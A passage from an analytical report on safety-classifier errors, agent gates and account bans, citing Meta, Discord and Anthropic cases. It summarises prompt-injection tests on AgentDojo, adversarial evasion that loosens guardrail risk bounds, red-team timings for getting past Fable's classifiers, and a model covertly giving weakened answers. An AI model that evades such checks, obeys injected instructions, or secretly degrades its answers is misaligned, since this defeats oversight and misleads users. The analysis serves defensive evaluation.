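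The chance of release can vary between cases, but the operator must know it for each one to weight the results correctly. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks unseen outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost, which could help an operator concentrate releases where they are most informative.

Whether random release is reasonable depends on the penalty. In the earlier illustration, wrongly closing an account did 300 units of harm and missing a harmful one did 100. At a precision of 15%, sparing a randomly chosen flagged account prevents an expected 255 units of harm and causes 15, so the experiment reduces harm even before anyone learns from it. If the penalty is instead a refused answer, and a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm, a release prevents an expected 0.85 units and still causes 15.

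Random release is unacceptable when a single miss could cause deaths or other irreversible harm, as with instructions for making a weapon. It is also hard to defend when the harm would fall on someone outside the service, such as a scam victim, who gains nothing from better statistics. Where it is acceptable, the operator should draw lots once per user, not once per attempt, because with a 2% chance on each attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. For the most dangerous subjects, the operator can refuse every flagged request but randomly exempt some users from the lasting restriction that would normally follow.

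A milder experiment varies the threshold. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that an operator can measure the difference in errors between two live systems by assigning cases to them at random. Suppose two thresholds each handle a million randomly assigned sessions, with the stricter one blocking 590 and the other 300. If the service later finds 10 harmful sessions among those that passed the stricter threshold and 30 among those that passed the other, about 20 of the 290 extra blocks hit harmful sessions and about 270 hit harmless ones. The counts are small, so chance could shift them somewhat, and the comparison doesn't measure errors among the 300 sessions that both thresholds would block. It also assumes that blocking one user doesn't affect another.

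Deng allows an automatic action only while enough recent, randomly chosen checks support its error rate, and sends everything else to a human analyst. In simulations on three public data sets, which assumed constant error rates, this rule automated 67% to 84% of decisions. Analysts still had to review the equivalent of 24% to 46% of all cases, partly because the checks added to their work. The number of checks matters because too few leave the operator waiting a long time for permission to automate, and too many use up the time that automation was supposed to save.

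### When a block changes what happens next

All four methods can estimate how many flags are wrong, but a block also changes how users behave. A harmless user may reword a refused question several times, which looks like an attempt to get around the filter. Other harmless users give up and leave.

A classifier can look better after the people it wrongly flagged leave. If it flags 1,000 harmless biology questions and 50 harmful ones in a month, its precision is just under 5%. If those flags then drive away most of the biologists, and it flags only 200 harmless questions alongside the same 50 harmful ones, precision rises to 20% even though the classifier hasn't improved. Valdrighi and colleagues study performative prediction, in which models change the population they predict. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that best fits the population it produced. That model's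 stability is therefore not evidence that it treated the original population well.

Ray proves a related result for AI agents with a gate that allows or blocks each action before it happens. Two systems can have the same classifier scores and behave identically without a gate, yet need very different amounts of blocking once the gate is active.

The proof compares two systems, A and B, on tasks with two steps. In an illustrative example, the first action is harmful 10% of the time, and the classifier gives every action the same score, so the scores don't separate harmful actions from harmless ones. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always harmless in both systems. If the gate blocks the first action, the agent in A proposes something harmless, but the agent in B tries again with an action that is harmful half the time. An operator that tolerates no harmful actions must block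 the first action in both systems. In A it can then allow the second, so it blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per task. In B it must block the second as well, which raises the average to 1.4.

No analysis of test scores and ungated records can distinguish A from B, because the difference appears only after a block. Collecting more data in shadow mode therefore won't help. The example is extreme, with an uninformative classifier and no tolerance for harm, but it is enough to rule out any general method of predicting a gate's effects from ungated data alone.

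Ray also tested gates on AgentDojo, a test suite in which an AI agent carries out office tasks with simulated tools. Some of the data the tools return contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent was a small, 7-billion-parameter language model, and Ray ran 949 episodes under each of three conditions. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and blocked scores of 0.5 or more, while the light gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and blocked scores of 0.7 or more.

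| | No gate | Light gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls. Blocking that many calls at random would presumably stop many attacks too, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the judge was good at recognising attacks. The light gate's overall reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance.

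The totals also don't show where the losses occurred. More than half the episodes came from a simulated workspace where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate blocked 85% of calls there and cut task success by more than a third, from 26.4% to 16.3%, with no measurable gain in protection.

Ray reran the 389 episodes from the other three settings and compared the same task and attack with and without each gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and five only when it was present. With the light gate, the figures were 29 and 22. According to Ray, blocking one action can send the agent down a different path, where another attack succeeds. Comparing only the totals would show seven fewer successful attacks with the light gate, even though the outcome changed in 51 episodes.

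Some of those changes were probably noise. In the same three settings, 45 attacks succeeded without a gate in the first run but 38 in the rerun. In the travel setting, the light gate blocked no calls in the first run, yet nine attacks succeeded with it and eight without. The 22 attacks that succeeded only with the light gate are therefore weak evidence that the gate caused their success. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the strict gate's 34 against five.

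A judge that does well on fixed test items may also help little in live use. Gemma-2-9B ranked harmful items above harmless ones fairly well in Ray's static test. As a gate in the banking setting, its strictest version blocked 35% of calls, and task success fell from 41% to 33%. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What a fair evaluation must report

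Ray argues that evaluations should include the miss and false positive rates at the threshold in use. AUC, a common alternative, summarises how well a classifier ranks harmful cases above harmless ones across all thresholds, but two classifiers with the same AUC can make very different errors at a given threshold. Evaluations should also describe the classifier's inputs and the cases used to set the threshold. If the threshold blocks everything, evaluators should state this instead of presenting a miss rate of zero as a success.

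For a gate on an AI agent, the main evidence should be runs of the same tasks with and without the gate. Evaluators should report completed tasks, the total number of blocks, any attacks that succeed only with the gate, and whether the agent can see that it was blocked. Ray's results are also a reason to repeat the runs without a gate, to measure how much outcomes vary by chance, and to report each setting separately.

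A live service has to disclose where its labels come from and how old they are. It should count blocked cases as unknown until someone has checked them independently. In the appeals example, reviewers had judged 40 of the 590 flags wrong and 10 right, and nobody had independently checked the other 540. Even if the operator trusts all 50 decisions, the precision of the flags could be anywhere from about 2% to 93%.

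## How adversaries evade the classifier or turn it on others

Determined offenders change their behaviour once a system starts to flag it, while most harmless users carry on as before. The figures so far mostly don't account for this change. Some offenders also find they can trigger automatic penalties against other people's accounts.

### Spam as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The spammer knows how the filter works and makes the lowest-cost changes that get each message past it. The spammer leaves a message unchanged if the changes would cost more than the message could earn, for example because the altered advert would no longer sell anything. Innocent senders never change their messages in this model.

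The researchers tested a standard filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They weighted a false positive ten times as heavily as a missed spam message, and tried three sets of limits on what spammers could change.

| | Spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before spammers adapt | 387 | 2 | 99.5% |
| After, with the first set of limits | 73 | 2 | 97% |
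| After, with the second | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| After, with the third | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The same two false positives appear in every row because the people who wrote those messages did nothing to evade the filter. By the last row, the filter blocks only those two innocent messages.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the spammers' changes. It caught between 317 and 388 spam messages and flagged at most one legitimate message. False positives fell because spammers in the model rarely send unaltered spam, so the filter can let through messages that resemble it. The result is encouraging, but it assumes the filter was built with knowledge of how burdensome each change is for the spammers and how they will respond. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting under one set of limits, the two sides never reached a stable outcome, and the filter's performance alternated between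 two levels.

### Why honest users adapt less

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a classifier to which everyone can adapt, including people who deserve to pass. For example, if a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, parents may fill an attic with books nobody reads. In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person will make any change that costs less than 2 and gets them accepted. The operator can allow for this by raising the threshold for acceptance. The researchers tested this approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the researchers had partly misjudged the spammers' costs.

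A higher bar also affects people who would have passed the old one. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses an example in which everyone with a score of at least 50 is qualified. If people can add up to 10 points with tolerable effort, an operator must raise the pass mark to about 60 to keep out the unqualified. Qualified people with scores in the fifties must then make an extra effort to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average effort this demands of qualified people the "social burden". Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 imposes a similar burden on biologists whose harmless questions are close to the forbidden ones.

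Most harmless users have little reason to put effort into avoiding flags. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, and an account is worth 300 units to its user, the expected loss is 0.15 units per message. Checking every message for risky wording would take more effort than that loss justifies. An offender whose message has a 90% chance of being flagged, and who would gain 100 units if it got through, can justify up to 90 units of effort to avoid the flag. Offenders can also reuse what they learn across many messages, while a harmless user may not know there is anything to avoid.

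Adapting starts to make sense for the few people who are wrongly flagged more often than others. At a false-positive rate of 5%, their expected loss is 15 units per message. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) describes activists who rework their posts to get past automated moderation, which takes time and resources. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups for whom adapting is harder or easier, and compares this with unequal access to tutoring for entrance tests. A company with a compliance department can probably rephrase its requests more easily than a freelancer who writes in a second language. Honest people who adapt also risk looking as if they are trying to evade the classifier.

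These models assume that people respond in the way that is best for them, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* concedes is unlikely in practice. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to replace this assumption with more realistic behaviour. A more realistic model would probably show a wider gap between offenders and honest users, because people who attack a system for a living have more practice at responding well than a teacher who uses it to plan lessons.

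### How evasion lowers precision

In the earlier example of a million sessions, the classifier flagged 90 harmful sessions and about 500 harmless ones. The next table shows what happens if some of the 90 offenders learn to avoid the flag while the harmless users change nothing.

| Share of the 90 who evade | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision | Harmless users flagged per offender |
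|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 500 | 15% | 5.6 |
| Half | 45 | 500 | 8% | 11 |
| 80% | 18 | 500 | 3.5% | 28 |
| 90% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 56 |

The false-positive rate is 0.05% in every row, so an operator who watches only that figure would notice nothing. The remaining offenders are also likely to be the careless ones, who may have been the least dangerous.

An operator who does notice may lower the threshold. Suppose this brings the number of harmful sessions flagged back up to 90 but doubles the false positives to 1,000. The system then catches as many offenders as it did at the start, but its precision falls from 15% to 8% and it penalizes twice as many harmless people.

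Lower precision can also be a sign of success. If half the offenders leave the service, the log shows the same 45 correct flags as it would if they had learned to evade the classifier. Only the unflagged sessions differ, with about 55 harmful sessions per million if the offenders evaded and about 10 if they left. To tell the two apart with any confidence, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged sessions and recognise violations that their authors had disguised.

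### What a fixed response gives an adversary

Under a fixed rule, a sender can tell whether a request's score reached the threshold by whether the request was visibly blocked or answered. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its outcomes in this way. Harmless users rarely see enough outcomes to learn anything, and they have no use for the knowledge. An attacker can learn from each result, and loses almost nothing by trying if the only penalty is a refusal.

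This is the best argument for a lasting penalty, because each failed attempt then loses the attacker an account. But losing an account hurts some people more than others. Suppose an attacker can replace an account for 2 units, while a harmless user with one old account loses 300 units' worth of contacts, files and purchases. If the service bans everyone behind the 590 flagged sessions, the 90 offenders lose 180 units and the 500 harmless users lose 150,000, so the offenders bear only about 0.1% of the total loss.

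The ban also prevents less harm than it seems to. Closing the 90 accounts prevents 9,000 units of harm if the offenders stay away, but only 3,000 if two-thirds of them return with a spare account and succeed. A longer ban doesn't help, because an offender who has abandoned an account doesn't care how long it stays closed. Making new accounts harder to open, for instance by checking identity documents, does hinder offenders, but it also keeps out harmless people who have no documents or don't want to hand them over.

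Some offenders can't easily replace a banned account. A fraudster may have spent a year building a seller's reputation, and someone who tricked their way into a verified-access programme would find it hard to do so again. A ban hurts these offenders about as much as it hurts an honest user. Bans therefore work better against abuse that requires an established account than against abuse that is just as easy from a new one.

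The time skilled testers need is a rough measure of how hard a classifier is to evade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get a single prohibited answer about hacking, and two days to extend this to longer tasks. About 2,000 private submissions against Fable produced no method that worked universally. Safeguards like these will stop most casual attackers, but two days of work is a small obstacle for a well-funded group, and once one person has found a method, others can reuse it with little effort.

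### How far a risk guarantee can slip

Ray puts a limit on how much damage evasion can do to a guardrail that an operator has calibrated on ordinary violations. If the risk over a whole task of H steps must stay below d, the basic method described earlier allows a miss rate of d / H at each step. An adversary then changes the text that the classifier reads, without changing the action itself, and this raises the miss rate by at most m. The miss rate per step is now at most d / H + m, and adding this up over H steps gives

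risk ≤ d + H × m

If the target is 5% over 10 steps and the weakness at each step, m, is two percentage points, the permitted miss rate per step rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The limit on the total risk then rises from 5% to 25%, an increase of four times the target.

The 25% is an upper limit, so the actual risk may be much lower. In the worst case, where every step is a violation, the misses are independent and the adversary gains the full 2% each time, the risk is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. It would be far smaller if only one step in ten were harmful. In Ray's supporting experiment, a single fixed change to the text made most of the tested classifiers miss clearly more violations.

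An operator can restore the original 5% guarantee by calibrating more strictly, but only if m is smaller than d / H, which is 0.5% here. If m were 0.3%, the operator could aim for a miss rate of 0.2% per step. That would require at least 499 known violations instead of 199, and the stricter threshold would block more harmless actions. If m were 2%, the target miss rate would be negative, so no threshold short of blocking everything could restore the guarantee by this method.

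The operator also has to know m, the largest increase that any permitted change could cause. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, gives only a lower limit on m, because a better attacker may find a change that causes a larger increase. This applies both to Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ and to Ray's experiment.

### The dispute over hidden safeguards

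If visible blocks help attackers, an operator may want to hide them. Anthropic tried this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Requests flagged for biology or cybersecurity led to a visible fallback, but for requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models, Fable itself would give a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

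Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company introduced the restriction because it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, and because it expects the developers most willing to break its terms of service to ignore a written ban. According to Constantin's *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (2026), the restriction was aimed at Chinese laboratories, but the fiercest reaction came from Western researchers.

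The argument for keeping a safeguard secret is that it reduces false positives. Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, is that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Mowshowitz makes the same argument in more detail. A visible downgrade shows people what does and doesn't trigger the classifier. To catch those who use that information, the operator has to flag a much wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

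Critics objected mainly to the deception. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models and called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Understanding AI reports a fear that the restriction would hinder academic research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the purpose as well as the secrecy, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for the work it made harder for others.

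Mowshowitz accepts the argument for a narrower safeguard but still thinks secrecy was a serious mistake. He argues that a hidden safeguard affecting 0.03% of queries is much worse than an open downgrade affecting 0.3% if the hidden one makes people worry about tampering in 3% of queries. Anthropic had told users that the safeguard existed but not when it applied, so anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning could suspect that the safeguard was the cause.

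Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

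A simple comparison supports the reversal. In Mowshowitz's figures, which are illustrative rather than measured, the visible safeguard affects 3,000 requests per million and the hidden one affects 300. If all these requests are harmless and each visible downgrade does 1 unit of harm, the hidden version is better only if each secretly weakened answer does less than 10 units. A user who is visibly downgraded still gets an answer from a good model and knows where it came from. But a researcher who trusts a secretly weakened answer may spend days looking for a fault in their own work.

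When penalties are secret, users also can't appeal them because they don't know about them, so the operator has to find every false positive by itself. Nobody outside the company can then check a claim of "very few false positives." A visible safeguard produces complaints, which the operator can use to narrow the safeguard.

The argument for secrecy is stronger when it concerns the details of the classifier. Hardt and colleagues say that secrecy is "not a robust solution" because information leaks, but they accept that good classification may sometimes require it. A service can tell a user that it has restricted them, and roughly why, without publishing its threshold or the exact score. This still gives an attacker some information, but it lets a harmless user know what happened and object.

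### Turning the penalty on someone else

Adversaries can also try to get harmless people penalized. Dalvi and colleagues mention deliberately induced false positives as a subject for future research, but their experiments cover only evasion. Attackers have an incentive to do this because a ban takes much less from them than from their victims. An attacker risks a spare account worth 2 units to destroy someone else's account worth 300. The more severe and lasting the automatic penalty is, the more harm the attacker can do with one success.

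Mass false reporting exploits systems that count user complaints. Suppose a platform automatically suspends the author of any post that gets 10 reports. If 1,000 people read a harmless post and each independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the average is one report, and the chance of 10 or more is about one in nine million. Ten independent reports would therefore be strong evidence of a violation, but ten people who dislike the author can coordinate to produce the same number in a few minutes. The rule treats their reports as independent, just as a strike system does when it counts one repeated error as three separate flags.

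The precision of such a rule depends mostly on the number of organised campaigns. If 200 posts that really break the rules reach the limit in a month, along with 100 targets of false reporting, precision is 67%. If the campaigns grow to 600 targets because the first ones worked, precision falls to 25%, even though ordinary readers are reporting as carefully as before. The campaigns will also probably single out people who have annoyed the organisers, such as journalists, activists and business rivals, rather than random users.

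Adversaries can also exploit penalties with a wide scope. In the earlier tutoring company example, OpenAI's rule depends on the traffic, not the motive, so a competitor could sign up as a student and deliberately get the whole company suspended.

When an intruder hijacks an account and uses it to send scams, the classifier may be right about the messages, but banning the account punishes its owner instead of the intruder. The owner could lose an account they have used for ten years because someone else controlled it for an afternoon.

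Ordinary accuracy figures don't show when a service bans people for messages that intruders sent from their accounts. Suppose a service bans 1,000 accounts, and the messages did break the rules in 950 cases, but intruders wrote them in 150 of those. Precision is 95% for identifying messages that broke the rules, but only 80% for identifying account owners who did. Expert relabelling wouldn't reveal the gap, because a reviewer who reads only the messages would confirm all 950 violations.

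False reporting and account hijacking are both hard to count because the log records them as normal violations. To measure false reporting, a platform could randomly sample posts that reached the limit, have reviewers judge them without seeing the number of reports, and check whether the same accounts keep reporting together. To measure hijacking, it could randomly sample bans and look for a new device, a changed password or an unusual location shortly before the violation. It has to do this before it deletes the login records, and owners need a way to contact it that doesn't depend on the account or email address the intruder has taken over.

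## Evidence from content moderation and account bans

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes estimates of how often it wrongly removes posts, but not of how often it wrongly bans people. The evidence on bans comes from individual cases, statements companies made after a failure, and one detailed decision by the board that reviews Meta's moderation.

### One removal in eleven

People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of it for breaking the rules, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to the same report. At the end of the first half of 2026, average precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community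 Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

At a precision of 91%, about one removal in eleven is wrong, which sounds much worse than "less than 0.1%". Both figures describe the same mistakes, the first as a share of removals and the second as a share of all posts. If Facebook removes 10,000 of every million posts and its precision is 91%, then 900 removals are wrong, which is 9% of removals but only 0.09% of posts. The 9% figure is more relevant when removals count towards a ban, because it is the chance that a particular removal was a mistake, while 0.09% is the average risk that a new post will be wrongly removed.

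Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day across both platforms (Nightingale, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*).

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of removed content as violating or not, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. This is the expert relabelling described earlier, and it doesn't depend on who appeals. But the reviewers apply Meta's rules, so a harmless post that breaks a badly written rule counts as a correct removal. Meta says the measurement covers most, but not yet all, of its enforcement.

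An overall precision figure mostly reflects the rules that Meta enforces most often. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million under its rule against violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of spam with 93% precision and 5 million violent posts with 60% precision. Overall precision would be 92.5%, even though two in five removals for violence would be wrong. Meta avoids this problem by estimating errors separately for each policy area and adding them up. The overall figure of 91% does not show how precise Meta is when the accusation is rare and serious, such as child exploitation.

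Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug increased the number of false positives by over 100% for "a very brief period" in late 2025, but doesn't give the length of that period. If precision is normally 90% and false positives double, precision falls to 82% on those days. If the bug lasts three days, precision for the whole quarter falls only from 90% to 89.7%. At the third quarter's pace, the bug would still add about 1.7 million wrongful removals over those three days.

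A fall in the number of mistakes doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech, and by August its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%. The digital rights organisation SMEX had objected to a similar, earlier figure because a platform that removes fewer posts will also remove fewer by mistake. This is a fair objection to the count, since if Meta removed 75% fewer posts and judged them as well as before, its mistakes would fall by 75% and its precision would stay the same. Meta first published global precision for the third quarter of 2025, after most of the reported fall, so the precision series can't show how much of that fall came from better decisions.

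### Two tracks to a permanent ban

Meta has two ways of turning judgments about posts into judgments about the people who posted them. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) describes them most clearly. Meta set up the board to review its moderation decisions independently, and this was the board's first case about a permanent ban.

On the slower track, Meta removes a post that breaks a rule and may add a strike to the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring longer restrictions. Meta disables an account once it reaches a set number of strikes, with a separate limit for severe violations. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta doesn't usually give one for a post more than 90 days old.

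The faster track requires only one violation that Meta considers "egregious", such as child sexual exploitation, a credible threat of violence, or some offences involving drugs or human exploitation. Meta decides these cases individually, based on factors such as the user's recent activity.

An error rate for posts has different consequences on each track. Suppose the limit is ten strikes and each strike independently has a 9% chance of being wrong. Hardly anyone would get ten wrong strikes, but 61% of the people who reach the limit would have at least one wrong strike and would still be below the limit if Meta had judged every post correctly. For someone who breaks the rules every week, the mistake only makes the ban come sooner. It matters far more to someone who had heeded the warnings and stopped breaking the rules. As with AI services, errors may also cluster on people who keep posting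 about the same subject, which would make a long run of wrong strikes much more likely for them.

On the faster track, a single error is enough for a ban, and precision can be lower for people than for posts. Suppose a system removes 100 posts for egregious violations and is right about 91 of them. The 91 come from 30 offenders, about three each, while the nine mistakes affect nine different people. If Meta bans everyone involved, nine of the 39 banned people, or 23%, did nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but repeat offenders would always make precision lower for people than for posts.

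Meta's published data doesn't show how large the gap is. Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* lists the volume of removals, their precision and the number of false positives, but only for content. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each track, which rules led to the single-violation bans, and how the figures vary by region and language. These figures would be useful, but they would not show how many bans were wrong.

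### The ban that the Oversight Board upheld

The board's case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. A third accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure and called her a whore. Meta also submitted two posts about other people, one with an anti-gay slur and one with a sexual image, as examples of the account's general behaviour.

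Meta did not review the threats promptly, and the journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew. After a first internal review, Meta removed only the post with the sexual insult. The threats stayed up until a second review, after which Meta permanently disabled the account. By then the account was close to the strike limit but still below it. Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same user, two of which had posted about the journalist.

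The board agreed with the ban because the threats were severe and the user had ignored many earlier warnings. But it was "seriously concerned" that Meta had left the journalist at risk for so long, and pointed out that a victim without contacts at the company would have had no recourse. The board also considered the delay unfair to the account holder, because faster penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

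Meta had restricted the account ten times in the previous year, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only blocked live broadcasting. Meta told the board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, although it does so on Facebook. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of them never do. Someone who threatens people in ordinary posts can therefore be restricted repeatedly without noticing, and then lose the account. The board suggested a read-only period, when the user could see posts but not publish any.

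For egregious violations, the board found no intermediate option between a permanent ban and relying on the strike system. It recommended considering a long but temporary suspension when there are mitigating factors. Doubt about the facts is another reason to have this option. Under the earlier assumptions, closing an account required a 75% chance that it was harmful. A reviewer who is 60% sure that a threat is serious can remove the post, but then has to choose between a permanent ban that the evidence doesn't justify and a strike that may have almost no effect.

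The board also found the published rules hard to follow and partly contradictory. One Meta page says a 30-day posting restriction may follow five strikes, and another says ten. Because the case was a pilot, the board issued general principles instead of formal recommendations.

Meta could address both the slow response to the journalist and the complaints about hasty bans. It could immediately remove a post with a bullseye over someone's face and take longer to decide whether to close the account, as long as the user can't post another threat in the meantime.

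### Wrongful bans in 2025 and 2026

A wrongful ban can result from a classifier misjudging a post or a person, or from a software fault. It can also happen when everything works as designed but the policy itself does the damage, such as by closing all of someone's accounts over one post. Improving the classifier addresses only the first of these causes.

The most damaging mistakes are false accusations of child exploitation. Charles Fossett-Lee owns a children's gym in Santa Barbara that offers classes from the age of three months. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* reports that Meta took down the gym's Facebook and Instagram accounts, a personal account and an Instagram account for the family's husky, citing child sexual exploitation. Meta restored them after the television station stepped in. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after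 being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, describes four more people who say Meta wrongly accused them of endangering children. One of them, Natalie Martinez, lost contact with a support group for her daughter's diabetes.

Meta has strong reasons to act quickly against child sexual exploitation. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of it to the US clearing house for such reports in the last quarter of 2025. A platform that waited for an appeal before removing such material would leave victims exposed. But a wrong accusation is unusually harmful too, because it can damage someone's reputation and make them fear a visit from the police. The seriousness of the offence makes both missed abuse and false accusations more harmful, so it doesn't by itself justify a lower threshold for a permanent ban.

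The gym's case also shows how a policy of closing linked accounts can turn one classifier error into several bans. The policy makes sense when an offender uses several accounts to harass someone, as in the board's case. In the gym's case, the closure of a dog's account is a fairly clear sign that Meta was acting against the person behind the accounts and had not found a separate violation on each.

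*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises cases from a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta removed it for fraud and deception and rejected their appeal a week later. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never told them which post was the problem. Without that information, no one outside Meta can tell whether a classifier misread a post, the account was hacked, or one of the Hansons' adverts broke a rule they didn't know about.

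Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, this is an example of the hijacking problem described earlier, and more accurate image recognition would not have helped her.

Some people lost their accounts again after Meta had restored them. The news site Slashdot's summary of BBC reporting describes a woman who got her dress shop's Instagram profile back after the BBC asked about it. Five minutes later, Instagram suspended her personal account again. Another user got his account back after a month of appeals, with an apology saying he had done nothing wrong. Within hours of the BBC's questions to Meta, he was locked out of Instagram again and, for the first time, out of Facebook. Constantin mentions an influencer whose account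 Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, and then reinstated.

None of these reports establishes why the bans came back, and the influencer's second ban had a new stated reason. One plausible explanation is that staff corrected the account's status without removing whatever had triggered the flag, such as an old photo or a link to another banned account. The system would then make the same mistake at its next check, much as Claude's classifiers process a flagged passage again with each new request. In the second BBC case, a human moderator apparently made the mistake too, reviewing the decision in June and confirming it.

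The number of wrongful bans is unknown. *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, puts it in the thousands, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. It also notes that Meta admitted some errors and denied a widespread problem. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals, and the Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible comments on its case. Many commenters said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content, and others said a stranger had taken over their account before the ban. People who sign petitions or contact reporters are not a random sample, and some may have broken the rules.

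Even an accurate system can wrongly ban thousands of people. If a platform disabled a million accounts and was right 99% of the time, it would still have banned 10,000 people by mistake. The platform could reasonably describe errors at that rate as "not widespread".

### Meta's case for newer AI

In response to these complaints, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that the company's newer AI tools find 10% more violations than human moderators, with 13% fewer mistakes. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

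The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that language models have taken over about half of the requests that once went to human moderators, and that Meta plans to raise this share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. An insider said the models still remove harmless content and that there is too little oversight for such a fast change.

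The 13% figure is encouraging but modest. If human reviewers were wrong about nine removals in 100, the new tools would be wrong about roughly eight. If Meta then made 15% more decisions because the tools are cheaper, the total number of mistakes would be about the same as before. The figure also compares the new tools with human staff, so it doesn't show how much better the new tools are than the older software that banned the five accounts. And it covers decisions about content rather than the bans that people are complaining about.

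Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems found more than twice as much violating content as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Meta says it uses a model for enforcement only after the model has consistently done better than existing methods in tests. This rule is sensible, but a test that compares models with experienced reviewers could miss mistakes they share. According to The Decoder, Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. The models may therefore learn those reviewers' mistakes too.

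Even if the new tools work as well as Meta says, they improve only future decisions. A user banned by an older tool in 2025 stays banned until a person or a system reviews the ban.

### Discord: a review that lifted nothing

In July 2026 the chat service Discord apologised for wrongly banning more than 8,000 accounts since May. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes users who lost their accounts over pictures of chessboards and of inventories from the video game Minecraft. One user said Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material because of a Minecraft screenshot.

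Discord checks images against known harmful material. Because offenders can crop or recolour a picture, its system looks for similar images as well as identical ones, so unrelated images sometimes match.

Discord's system was meant to pause a user's uploads while a member of staff looked at the image, according to a company statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). A bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug kept the ban from ending automatically, so it "just stayed in place" after staff had reviewed the image and cleared the account.

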